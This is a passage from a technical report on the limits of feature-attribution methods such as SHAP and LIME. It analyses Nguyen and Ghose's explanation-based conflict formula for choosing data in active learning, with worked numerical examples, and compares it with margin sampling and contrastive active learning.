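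Clark and colleagues used the same settings of layer-wise relevance propagation as Lapuschkin and colleagues, and found that it highlights a watermark even in networks that have no reason to use it. This weakens the famous example of the source tag on the horse photos. The better evidence that the horse classifier relied on the tag is that its support for "horse" dropped when the researchers cut the tag out.

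The result has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. The experiments cover one type of network and five methods at default settings, and they don't include LIME or Grad-CAM. The watermark was an imperfect clue, so the confounded networks relied on it only partly. The researchers also ignored the sign of the scores, which may have removed a real difference, since a network that uses the watermark should count it as evidence for "dog". The small effect of training was statistically significant for every method, so the heatmaps do depend on what the network has learned, but too weakly for someone to notice in a single heatmap.

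### What the impossibility theorems prove

The experiments don't show whether a better implementation of SHAP would solve the problem. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that even a better implementation can't be relied on to show whether a model's output changes when one feature, such as the brightness of a watermark, changes a little.

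The theorem covers methods with two properties. *Completeness* means that the feature scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over some reference data. This is the property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, with that average as the base value. *Linearity* means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

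The trouble comes from the reference data, which can lie far from the input in question. Take an invented model with a single feature that ranges evenly from −1 to 1, and explain its output at 0. With only one feature, the SHAP score is just the output at 0 minus the average output. Here are three such models:

| | Output | Average output | SHAP score at 0 | Responds to small changes around 0? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
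| Model A | Always 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Model B | Equal to the feature | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Model C | 0 between −0.2 and 0.2, then falls in a straight line to −2.5 at each end | −1 | 1 | No |

Models A and B have the same score, although only B responds to the feature. Model C has a high score, although its output does not change near 0. Someone who takes a high score to mean that the model is sensitive to the feature at that point misjudges both B and C.

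The general proof uses the same trick. Whatever a model does near the input, there is another model that does the same thing there and has any score you like, because its behaviour further away makes up the difference. Now suppose a user has some rule for deciding from the scores whether the model responds to a feature. Call its chance of catching a model that does respond its *sensitivity*, and its chance of clearing a model that doesn't its *specificity*, each for the hardest model of its kind. Then

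$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the feature can take many values around the input, so it doesn't cover a feature that records only whether a word is present or absent. It also assumes that some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, and that the set of possible models is rich enough to contain the bent alternatives, as it is for ordinary neural networks.

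More importantly, this worst-case result proves that misleading models exist, not that training usually produces them. To see what happens in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed one feature at a time, and checked whether the scores predicted which changes mattered. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method performed close to chance. The tabular results are more relevant, though, because each image feature was a single pixel, and people don't look for faults in single pixels.

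Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth, where even combining any finite number of explanations is uninformative.

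There is a more direct way to find out whether a model responds to a feature, which is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many random changes this takes. Suppose that the output can't change faster than some known rate L, and that the user wants to detect an effect of size ε when the feature moves by up to δ. With n runs, the test never accuses a model that ignores the feature, and its sensitivity is

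$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough for a sensitivity of 92%. Testing ten pixels together takes roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%, because the number of combinations grows quickly. The direct test therefore takes far fewer runs for someone who already knows what to test.

### Attributions as a source of suspicions

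This suggests the best defence of attributions, which is that they only need to give a person ideas worth checking, even if they aren't right. Günther and colleagues themselves say that their negative result may not be a big problem when people use explanations to explore data or debug code.

The practitioner who sees "like" underlined in a sarcastic review suspects that the model misreads sarcasm, so she finds 100 sarcastic reviews in the pool and has them labelled. If the model gets 60 of them wrong, when it normally gets 10 in 100 wrong, she has found a fault, even if LIME misrepresented how the model reached its first prediction. If it gets 10 wrong, she drops the idea. Checking her suspicion against labels also protects her from the confirmation bias that misled some of the practitioners in Balayn and colleagues' study.

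Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, show how thorough such checks can be for text. They start with a list of suspected shortcuts, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for a given text. One of their datasets contains pairs of sentences that may contradict each other, and pairs with the word "never" in them are more often labelled as contradictions. To find out whether a classifier relies on such a pattern, they do the following:

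1. Check that the pattern goes with the label in one part of the labelled data, and again in a separate part.
2. Look at examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. A classifier that relies on "never" will predict "contradiction" too often here.
3. Rewrite examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and measure how much the predicted probability drops.

On the sentence pairs, nine of ten patterns passed all the checks for one language model, BERT, but only six did for another, RoBERTa. On movie-review sentiment, none passed. A given model may therefore not use a pattern that exists in the data, and the checks can show whether it does.

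But in this study the suspicions came from a language model that had read unlabelled training examples, rather than from attributions. This is the main weakness of the defence. If all the proof comes from the labelled data, then attributions are just one source of suspicions among several, and they have to produce better ones than a list of the model's errors, a language model or the practitioner's own experience.

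The defence also doesn't apply to faults that nobody suspects. As the blurred backgrounds showed, a practitioner can't conclude from normal-looking heatmaps that the model has no faults.

False alarms also use up labels. If each check takes 100 labels and one in five suspected faults is real, finding each real fault takes an average of 500 labels, though all of them can be used in the next round of training.

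## How do two inputs with similar attributions but different predictions lead to a choice of data?

To simulate the practitioner, Nguyen and Ghose define surprising behaviour using pairs of inputs. Two inputs form a *conflicting pair* if the model predicts different labels for them but the attributions for the two predictions are similar. Their intuition is that the model may need more examples like these to tell the two inputs apart. The algorithm looks for conflicting pairs in a small sample of the pool, then picks pool examples that resemble the inputs in those pairs.

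### Scoring conflicts in the sample

The algorithm starts with a random sample from the pool, no larger than the explanation budget (typically hundreds of examples, against hundreds to thousands for the labelling budget). For each sampled input *i* there are two lists of numbers:

- *x′ᵢ* describes the input in the terms that the explanation uses. For text, this is usually a 1 for every word that is present and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. The model itself may work with something less readable.
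- *qᵢ* holds the attributions, one score per feature, from an explainer such as LIME or SHAP.

Conflict scores then take three steps.

1. Measure how similar the explanations are. For each input, multiply every feature's value by its attribution. Then take the dot product for every pair of inputs, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

$$A_{ij} = (q_i \odot x'_i) \cdot (q_j \odot x'_j)$$

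The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. For text, A is positive if the attributions of shared words mostly have the same sign in both explanations, and negative if they mostly have opposite signs.

2. Record disagreement. Set B to 1 if the model predicts different labels for the two inputs, and to 0 if it predicts the same label.

3. Add up each input's conflicts:

$$C = (A \odot B)\,\mathbb{1}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad C_i = \sum_j A_{ij} B_{ij}$$

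where 𝟙 is a column of ones. An input scores high if its explanation resembles those of many inputs with a different predicted label.

Nguyen and Ghose give an example with three inputs, the first of which has a different predicted label from the other two. A and B are matrices with one row and one column per input, and these are their entries for the three pairs:

| Pair | Similarity A | Disagreement B | Amount added to both inputs' conflict scores |
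| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Inputs 1 and 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Inputs 2 and 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Each input also has a similarity of 1 to itself, which adds nothing because B is 0 there. Input 2 therefore scores 0.7 and input 3 scores 0.8. Input 1 conflicts with both of them, so it has the highest score, 1.5.

Its score also equals the other two scores combined. When there are only two predicted labels, the total scores for each label are always equal, because every conflicting pair has one input with each label and adds the same amount to both inputs' scores. If the model predicts that 190 of 200 sampled reviews are positive and 10 are negative, and all the explanations are equally similar, each negative review scores 19 times as high as each positive one. So a high conflict score may only mean that the model rarely predicts that input's label.

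The model predicts that both of the restaurant reviews that motivated the method are positive, so their entry in B is 0 and they don't count as a conflicting pair. Even if the predictions differed, underlining "love" in one review and "like" in the other would add nothing to A, because the two words are separate features.

Multiplying attributions by feature values makes little difference for text, since an absent word has no score anyway, but it matters more for tables. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. The score therefore already includes the value, and A counts it twice. A also omits any feature with a value of zero, even if that zero determined the prediction, as it might for a loan applicant with no missed payments.

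### Searching the pool

The algorithm next compares every pool example *k* with every sampled input, and gives more weight to the inputs with high conflict scores:

$$W_k = \sum_j C_j \,(x'_k \cdot x'_j)$$

It sends the examples with the highest W to the annotators, up to the labelling budget. Nguyen and Ghose condense the whole selection into one expression:

$$W = X'_{inc}\Big(\big((A \odot B)\,\mathbb{1}\big)\,\mathbb{1}^{T} \odot X'_s\Big)^{T}\,\mathbb{1}$$

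Here each row of X′_inc is a pool example and each row of X′ₛ is a sampled input.

They also tune the explainer's settings, such as how many altered copies it may use, to minimise the retrained model's error on validation data. This favours settings that lead to useful training data, which may not be the settings that describe the model most accurately. Different settings can select different examples, so under the objective as written, the practitioner needs labels for each selection before she can compare them. Those labels are already available in a simulation on a labelled dataset, but in a deployed system they would have to be collected.

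### Finishing the example

The paper gives vectors for the three sampled inputs but stops before scoring any pool examples. The rest of the calculation and its implications are this report's analysis of the formula, not findings of the paper.

Because dot products can be added before or after multiplying, the sum collapses:

$$W_k = x'_k \cdot v, \qquad v = \sum_j C_j\, x'_j$$

So however many conflicts the sample contains, the algorithm searches the pool with a single vector, *v*. In the example,

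$$v = 1.5\,(0.7,\ 0.2) + 0.7\,(0.34,\ 1.15) + 0.8\,(-0.1,\ 3) = (1.208,\ 3.505)$$

Now suppose that the pool contains an exact copy of each sampled input:

| | Vector | Conflict score C | Score W of an identical pool example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input 1 | (0.7, 0.2) | 1.5 | 1.55 |
| Input 2 | (0.34, 1.15) | 0.7 | 4.44 |
| Input 3 | (−0.1, 3) | 0.8 | 10.39 |

The copy of input 1 ranks last, although input 1 has by far the most conflict. The copy of input 3 scores almost seven times as high. Nguyen and Ghose intend the opposite, which is to favour inputs that appear in many conflicting pairs.

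(The numbers are only illustrative. Three inputs with two features each couldn't produce exactly this matrix A. Changing the 0.3 to about 0.13 would fix that, and C would stay the same because inputs 2 and 3 have the same predicted label.)

### Long vectors win

Most of the reversal comes from vector length. A dot product grows with the length of both vectors, and input 3's vector is about four times as long as input 1's. Length affects the scores in two ways, because a long vector has more influence on *v* and copies of it then score higher against *v*. A pool example at (0, 10), which is far from all three inputs, would score 35.

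In *Understanding and Improving Proximity Graph based Maximum Inner Product Search*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in four real collections of between 137,000 and 5 million vectors. They ran 1,000 searches on each collection and kept the ten items with the largest dot products from each search. The longest 5% of vectors made up between 87.5% and 100% of these results. Even in a music collection where a vector at the 95th percentile was only 1.16 times as long as the median, the longest 5% made up 89.5% of the results. The bias also grew with the size of the collection, which is a problem for a pool of millions.

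When texts are encoded as vectors of ones and zeros that mark which words they contain, a vector's length depends on how many different words the text has. Each word's weight in *v* is the total conflict score of the sampled texts that contain it, and a pool text's score is the sum of its words' weights. For example, if all three sampled inputs are reviews containing "the", but only the first contains "like", then "the" has a weight of 3.0 and "like" has a weight of 1.5. As long as most weights are positive, the algorithm will tend to pick long reviews full of common words.

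An obvious remedy is to scale every vector to a length of 1, so that only its direction matters. The table shows the scores of the three copies under this and two other changes:

| | Copy of input 1 | Copy of input 2 | Copy of input 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original formula | 1.55 | 4.44 | 10.39 |
| Scale the pool vectors only | 2.12 | 3.70 | 3.46 |
| Scale the pool and sample vectors | 2.07 | 2.26 | 1.83 |
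| Scale both, and use the best single match instead of the sum | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Length is only part of the problem, because scaling everything moves the copy of input 1 from last place to second but ranks the copy of input 2 first, even though it has the lowest conflict score.

### One vector for many conflicts

Adding the sampled inputs together causes the rest of the problem. Inputs 2 and 3 point in similar directions, so they reinforce each other, and input 2 gains from lying between the other two. After scaling, *v* points about 33 degrees away from input 1 and 24 degrees away from input 2. A pool example in exactly that direction would score 2.48, more than a copy of any sampled input, even though it isn't especially like any of them.

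Search engines have long combined documents into a query in a similar way. Rocchio relevance feedback, described in Stanford NLP's online textbook, moves the query towards the average of the documents known to be relevant and away from the average of those known to be irrelevant. Sampled inputs with negative conflict scores likewise move *v* away from themselves.

But an average is a poor query when the targets are scattered. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a single query vector trained on such targets ends up in the middle and may be too far from all of them to find any. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Embeddings*, found that four existing search models did worse when the relevant documents were further apart. On an artificial task with five scattered targets per query, a model that produced one query vector found all five at most 21%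 of the time, while one that produced several vectors found them every time. On two sets of real questions, using several vectors improved results by only 4% and 21% overall, but by 5% and 144% on the questions with the most scattered answers.

These query vectors come from trained models, while *v* is a plain sum, so the numbers don't apply directly to *v*, but the geometry does. In a sample of 200 reviews, some conflicts might involve sarcasm and others foreign words or sports results, and there is little reason to expect one direction to suit them all.

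Keeping the sampled inputs separate would avoid this. The last row of the table scores each pool example by its best single match, weighted by that match's conflict score, which puts the copy of input 1 clearly first. Another option is to search once per sampled input and take results from each list in turn, as Chen and colleagues do with their query vectors. Each input's share of the turns could be proportional to its conflict score. With a labelling budget of 200, input 1 would then get 100 labels, input 2 would get 47 and input 3 would get 53.

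### Near-duplicates

The formula also scores each pool example without regard to what else is in the batch. If the pool contains 200 near-copies of input 3, they can use up a labelling budget of 200, although the second copy teaches the model much less than the first. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) makes the same criticism of any rule that simply takes the highest-scoring examples, which includes rules that don't use explanations, such as ordinary margin sampling.

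Kothawade, Kaushal and colleagues (2021), in *Submodular Mutual Information for Targeted Data Subset Selection*, tested a close relative of the formula. Their rule GCMI sums each pool example's similarity to a small set of target examples, which is W without the conflict weights. *Submodlib* (2022), which describes a software library that includes the rule, calls it "a pure retrieval function" because it ignores diversity. Kothawade and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with very few examples of two classes, used a handful of images from those classes as targets, and compared several ways to choose more data. These are some of the gains in accuracy on the two classes, in percentage points:

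| | CIFAR-10 (photos), 400 new labels | MNIST (digits), 70 new labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| Summed similarity (GCMI) | 17.6 | 29.4 |
| Summed similarity plus a diversity term | 18.2 | 31.3 |
| Log-determinant rule, which also rewards diversity | 26.5 | 28.0 |

Diversity helped a lot in one case, helped a little in two, and hurt slightly in the fourth. Even without diversity, summed similarity did far better than random sampling. Retrieval by summed similarity can therefore work well under the right conditions, and the conditions in this experiment were quite favourable. The researchers already knew which classes needed help, so their targets belonged together. They also measured similarity by direction only, which removes the advantage of long vectors. And they compared images by the gradients they produce in the model,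 which carry some information about how the model handles each image.

### The pool is never explained

By contrast, the W formula compares pool examples only by their features x′. Attributions enter only through the conflict scores C, which belong to the sampled inputs, so the algorithm needs no explanations or predictions for the rest of the pool.

This saves a lot of computing. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that Kernel SHAP took about 3.5 seconds per text for BERT, a mid-sized language model, on a single data-centre GPU. That is more than 150 times as long as one prediction. Explaining a sample of 200 would therefore take under 12 minutes, while explaining a million pool examples would take 40 days. The 200 explanations take about as long as 30,000 predictions. Uncertainty sampling needs a prediction for every example in the pool, so explaining the sample is faster for a pool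 of a million but not for one of a few thousand. Nguyen and Ghose use a faster variant, Partition SHAP, which groups features into a hierarchy. If the hierarchy is balanced, the computation needed for an exact result grows with the square of the number of features instead of exponentially, according to the documentation of the SHAP software library.

The drawback is that the algorithm can't check whether the model treats the examples it picks the same way as the sampled ones. Two reviews can share most of their words even though the model relies on different words in each. In simulated data, *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) found two groups of inputs that received similar predictions for different reasons, and separated them by clustering their SHAP scores. The formula can separate such groups only if their raw features differ in the right way.

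In tables, raw features also come in different units. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) points out that a distance or similarity between raw features has to compare dollars with metres, whereas attributions are all in the units of the model's output. In the W formula, an income of 30,000 would far outweigh an age of 40 unless someone rescaled the columns first.

Surprisingly, the search doesn't use the attributions to decide which features matter. Suppose an explainer gives "like" a high score and "the" a score near zero. These scores affect how much the review conflicts with others, but both words get the same weight from that review when the algorithm builds *v*. The practitioner would instead search for the underlined word. The algorithm could come closer to this by multiplying each word's contribution to *v* by the size of its attribution in the sampled review.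 This would take little extra compute because it needs no further explanations.

Explaining the whole pool has also become more feasible. *Beyond Surface Alignment* describes a second model that learns to predict SHAP scores directly, in under 50 milliseconds per text. At that speed, a million texts would take less than 14 hours, and the algorithm could then compare pool examples by their estimated attributions.

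### Variants that use true labels

The pool has no labels, but the original training data does. Nguyen and Ghose suggest two other definitions of surprising behaviour that use them:

- *A wrong prediction with similar explanations.* The model mislabels an input, but the explanation for the predicted label resembles the explanation for the true one. They take this as a sign that the model's mapping from features to labels is off.
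- *Different true labels with similar explanations.* Two inputs have different true labels, but the explanation for the first one's label resembles the explanation for the second one's label. This may mean that the model can't separate the two classes well and needs more examples of this kind.

Both variants need an explainer that can explain any class, not just the predicted one, as LIME and SHAP can. Nguyen and Ghose say that suitable choices of the matrices A and B would cover both variants, but don't write them out. The first variant concerns one input at a time, so only the diagonals of A and B would matter. In the second, B would be 1 when the true labels differ, and A would compare the explanations for those labels.

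Written this way, the first variant fails for a classifier with two classes. The two probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and SHAP's scores for "negative" are its scores for "positive" with the signs reversed. In the "Not great" example, SHAP gave −0.4 and +0.1 for "positive", so it would give +0.4 and −0.1 for "negative", and their dot product is −0.17. With two classes the dot product can never be positive, so the variant would never flag a mistake, though it could with three or more.

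The signs of the attributions are also a problem in the second variant. For example, suppose a sincere and a sarcastic review both contain "like", and the model always treats the word as praise. The true labels differ, so B is 1. But "like" counts in favour of the sincere review's true label and against the sarcastic review's, so it lowers A. Explaining both reviews for the same class, "positive", would fix this, because the attributions for "like" would then have the same sign.

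The variants also depend on the model making mistakes, or at least struggling, on its training data. A model that fits that data almost perfectly will make few wrong predictions to study, so labelled examples it hasn't trained on would be a better source of them.

### What the formula assumes

Nguyen and Ghose state two assumptions. One is that an explanation is a list of weights, one per feature. Most popular explainers produce such a list, but the formula also needs each position in the list to mean the same thing for every input. This holds for words and table columns but usually not for pixels, because the same position can show a dog in one photo and grass in another.

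The other assumption is that dot products can stand in for the person who searches the pool. The paper calls this "probably reasonable" but says user studies are needed to confirm it. For the sarcastic review, the practitioner might look for one-star ratings that contain words of praise. The formula, however, adds up the weights of separate words, so it cannot represent a word that matters only in combination with another. A long, sincere five-star review could easily outrank a short sarcastic one.

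This affects how to interpret any simulation, including the first one that Nguyen and Ghose ran on movie reviews. If the formula chooses useful data, that is evidence for the formula, but a practitioner might choose better or worse. Poor choices may come from the vector arithmetic rather than the explanations.

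## What do pairs with similar attributions and different predictions reveal, and what do they miss?

Nguyen and Ghose's intuition is that a model needs more examples like those in its conflicting pairs. This is plausible, but it depends on how similar the attributions are. When attributions add up to the model's output, two inputs with nearly the same attributions must have similar outputs. If their predicted labels still differ, both predictions must be close to the decision boundary, and margin sampling would find them without explanations.

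### Similar scores mean similar outputs

Suppose that SHAP explains the same output for inputs x and y, such as the probability of "positive", and starts from the same base value. Each output is the base value plus the scores, so the base value cancels when we subtract one output from the other:

$$|f(x) - f(y)| = \Big|\sum_i \big(\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(y)\big)\Big| \le \sum_i |\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(y)|$$

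Here is an example in which the base value and the threshold for "positive" are both 0.5:

| | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 | Output | Predicted label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input x | 0.30 | −0.28 | 0.52 | Positive |
| Input y | 0.29 | −0.31 | 0.48 | Negative |

The scores differ by 0.01 and 0.03, so the outputs are at most 0.04 apart. The threshold lies between the outputs, so each is within 0.04 of it. With two classes, the margin is twice the distance from the threshold, so each margin is at most 0.08; here both are 0.04. Margin sampling would pick these inputs early.

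*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) proves the special case that if a model gives two inputs different outputs, their Shapley values must differ for at least one feature. Under these conditions, two inputs with *identical* attributions can't have conflicting predictions. The paper also shows that attributions can differ when outputs don't. For example, an input with scores of −0.28 and 0.30 also has an output of 0.52, but its attributions are very different from those of x and y. Many uncertain inputs will have no partner with similar attributions, so a strict search for conflicting pairs finds only some of the inputs that margin sampling finds, and it also requires running an explainer.

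Attributions could still help sort the uncertain inputs. Two reviews can both have an output of 0.52 for quite different reasons, and a team might want to spread its labels across those reasons. But the formula from Nguyen and Ghose adds all the conflicts into one search vector, so it doesn't use these differences.

### Conflicts between confident predictions

The formula doesn't require nearly identical attributions, however. It measures similarity with a dot product, which can be large when two explanations agree about one word and disagree about the rest. Take two invented reviews, again with a base value of 0.5:

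| | great | pricey | inedible | Output | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review A | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Review B | 0.40 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Their dot product is 0.16, almost the same as the 0.17 for x and y. But the model is fairly confident about both reviews, so the formula can select data that margin sampling probably wouldn't. It is less clear that this data would be useful. The model treats "great" as praise in both reviews and gives "inedible" more weight, as a good classifier should. Long reviews share many words, so harmless conflicts like this one are probably common.

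Cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, would distinguish the two cases, because it is above 0.99 for x and y but only 0.54 for reviews A and B.

The boundary argument also fails if the attributions explain different classes. SHAP can produce a separate set of scores for each class, as SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* demonstrates with six emotions. If a team computes each review's attributions for its predicted label, "sick" might add 0.4 to the probability of "positive" in a concert review and 0.4 to the probability of "negative" in a restaurant review. The attributions would match even if the model were 90% confident in both predictions. If the team explained "positive" for both reviews, the scores for "sick" would have opposite signs, so the attributions would no longer match.

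With more than two classes, explaining the same class for both inputs isn't enough. The boundary argument only works if the attributions are similar for both of the predicted classes. Suppose a five-class model gives one review a 25% chance of being "very positive" and 18.75% for each of the other classes, and gives another review 25% for "very positive" and 75% for "negative". The two reviews could have identical attributions for "very positive" but different predicted labels, even though the model is fairly confident that the second review is negative.

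Both explanations must also start from the same value. LIME doesn't guarantee this, because it fits a separate linear formula with its own intercept to each text (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for a linear image classifier, the intercept is the classifier's output for an averaged version of the image. Two images could each have two scores of 0.1 but intercepts of 0.2 and 0.6, which gives outputs of 0.4 and 0.8. LIME's settings can also change the scores, so the same two texts could conflict under one setting and not under another. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the score for the word "came" changed from negative to positive as they widened the range of altered copies that counted as close to the original.

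SHAP's base value can also vary between texts. In an older version of SHAP's documentation, three movie reviews have base values of −2.17, −0.72 and −2.18 in log-odds, where 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The explainer hides words by replacing them with a placeholder, so a fully hidden review keeps its length, and this classifier tends to rate longer reviews as more positive. Two reviews with identical scores but base values of −2.17 and −0.72 could have probabilities of 0.33 and 0.67. The difference in predictions would come entirely from review length, which doesn't appear in the scores. Base values often differ by less. In SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, two reviews have base values of 0.437 and 0.461 on the probability scale.

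For images, researchers often rescale heatmaps before they compare them. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, benchmarked 13 attribution methods after converting each heatmap to absolute values and stretching it to run from 0 to 1. This is reasonable when the question is where the evidence lies, but it removes the information that the boundary argument needs. With a base value of 0.5, these three inputs end up with the same map:

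| Original scores | Output | Rescaled map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30, 0.10, 0 | 0.90 | 1, 0.33, 0 |
| 0.03, 0.01, 0 | 0.54 | 1, 0.33, 0 |
| −0.30, −0.10, 0 | 0.10 | 1, 0.33, 0 |

*Visual-TCAV* (2024) reports a related problem with maps that show where a concept, such as a planted tag, appears in an image. When the researchers rescaled each image's map separately, the maps showed much more activation on images without the tag.

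### The sarcastic review goes unnoticed

With two classes, a conflicting pair contains exactly one error if both inputs belong to the same class, and either no errors or two if they belong to different classes. The formula can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't use the true labels of the sampled inputs.

The two restaurant reviews have different true labels but the same predicted label, so one prediction must be wrong. They still don't count as a conflicting pair, because a conflicting pair must have different predictions.

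The sarcastic review might instead conflict with an honest one-star review, which shares the word "1-star" and which the model correctly labels as negative. Suppose that in the sarcastic review "like" has a score of +0.50 and "1-star" has a score of −0.03, for an output of 0.97. If "1-star" also scores −0.03 in the honest review, the dot product of the two reviews is 0.0009, far below the 0.16 for the harmless pair of reviews A and B. The conflict is tiny because the model gives the star rating little weight, which is the fault the practitioner wants to find. For the dot product to reach 0.16, "1-star" would need a score of −0.40 in both reviews. The sarcastic review's output would then fall to 0.60, where margin sampling might find it anyway.

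The sarcastic review could also conflict with a negative review such as "I didn't like the food", if "like" has a positive score in both. But then every sincere review with a similar score for "like" would conflict with that negative review too, so sarcastic reviews would get no priority over sincere ones, which are much more common.

A better formula wouldn't solve this without more information. Suppose two websites have the same reviews and the same classifier, but a single star is the worst rating on one and a rare honour on the other, as in some restaurant guides. On the second site, "I gave them a 1-star rating" is sincere praise. The predictions and attributions are identical on both sites, so any rule based only on the model and the unlabelled pool will treat them alike, even though the classifier is wrong about that review on only one of them. This limit also applies to margin sampling.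 Mougan and colleagues cite similar theorems, which show that it is impossible in general to predict how much a model has deteriorated on new, unlabelled data. A practitioner can do better because she knows what a star means. Random sampling doesn't detect confident errors either, but it sends confident predictions to annotators as often as they occur in the pool.

### Contrastive Active Learning

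The basic idea of looking for similar inputs with different predictions doesn't require attributions. Margatina, Vernikos and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning by Acquiring Contrastive Examples*, propose a query strategy called Contrastive Active Learning (CAL), which measures similarity inside the model instead. They use BERT, which turns each text into a vector before a final layer classifies it. Each round works like this:

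1. Run the current model on all the labelled texts and all the pool texts, and keep each text's vector and predicted probabilities.
2. For each pool text x, find the k labelled texts whose vectors are closest to its own.
3. Measure how far the model's prediction for x diverges from its predictions for these neighbours, and take the average:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x_l)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

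4. Label the pool texts with the highest scores, up to the labelling budget.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. If a neighbour has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for the two classes, a pool text with 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.03, and one with 0.4 and 0.6 scores 0.33.

Unlike the conflict formula, CAL checks every pool text rather than a sample of 200, and it selects the conflicting text itself rather than others that share its words. It also uses the size of the disagreement, not just whether the labels differ, so the highest-scoring texts needn't be on the boundary. A pool text with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 scores 0.46 if its neighbours have 0.99 and 0.01, even though they all have the same predicted label. One with 0.45 and 0.55, whose neighbours have 0.55 and 0.45, scores only 0.02 despite the different labels. Margatina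 and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't guarantee examples near the boundary.

They tested CAL on seven datasets: two of movie reviews, three for sorting texts by topic, one about whether a passage answers a question, and one about whether two questions mean the same thing. They started with labels for 1% of each pool and added 2% per round until they reached 15%. They ran each experiment with five random seeds. CAL was clearly the most accurate method on the three topic datasets. It was slightly better than entropy sampling on three others, and on the short movie reviews most methods did about equally well. Entropy sampling came second overall, ahead of more complicated methods that cluster the pool to get a diverse batch.

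The researchers also tested some of the final models on data from a different source. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Training data and test data | Random sampling | Entropy sampling | CAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short movie reviews, then long ones | 76.3 | 75.4 | 79.0 |
| Long movie reviews, then short ones | 82.5 | 85.5 | 85.0 |
| Pairs of questions, then pairs of tweets | 85.9 | 85.1 | 86.2 |

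Only the first row shows a clear advantage for CAL. In the other two, its lead or deficit against the best alternative is small compared with the variation between runs. (Other researchers have since retested the method.)

To check that the ranking matters, Margatina and colleagues reversed it on a dataset of news topics, so that it picked the texts whose predictions were closest to those of their neighbours. Even with 15% of the pool labelled, the model was no better than at the start, and at times it was worse. This shows that the model learns almost nothing from some texts and that CAL's score can identify them, but it doesn't show that contrast is the reason. The model probably already classifies texts whose predictions match their neighbours' with high confidence, so reversing entropy sampling, which the experiment didn't test, might do just as badly.

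CAL and entropy sampling seem to choose similar kinds of text. When measured with a model trained on all the labels, the average entropy of their selections was 0.231 for CAL and 0.240 for entropy sampling, compared with 0.132 for random sampling. This fits the boundary argument, since looking for disagreement between similar inputs largely finds inputs the model is uncertain about.

Margatina and colleagues attribute CAL's remaining advantage to its choice of more representative texts, but their evidence is doubtful. They define a text's density as one divided by its average distance to its nearest neighbours, and a batch's representativeness as one divided by the average density of its texts. A higher score therefore means that the texts are further from their neighbours. CAL scores highest and random sampling lowest, although randomly chosen texts ought to be typical of the pool.

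In another experiment, CAL did much worse when it found neighbours by comparing the words in the texts, or with a version of BERT that hadn't been trained on the task, than when it used the trained model's representations. This gives some support to using the trained model to measure similarity, as attributions also do. But it counts against searching the pool by shared words, as the conflict formula does with text. The comparison covers only one dataset.

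CAL has the same problem with sarcasm. If the model gives the sarcastic review a 97% chance of being positive and its neighbours 98%, the review's score is about 0.002. Margatina and colleagues also tried a variant that could do better, which compares each prediction with the neighbours' true labels instead of their predicted probabilities. A sarcastic neighbour that an annotator had labelled negative would contribute −ln 0.03, or about 3.5, to the average. The variant was slightly less accurate overall on the news dataset, but that is weak evidence about whether it finds rare, confident errors.

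CAL is also faster than explaining the whole pool. It took about 25 minutes on average to choose a batch across the seven datasets, compared with 7 minutes for entropy sampling.

### When do contrasting examples reduce the number of labels?

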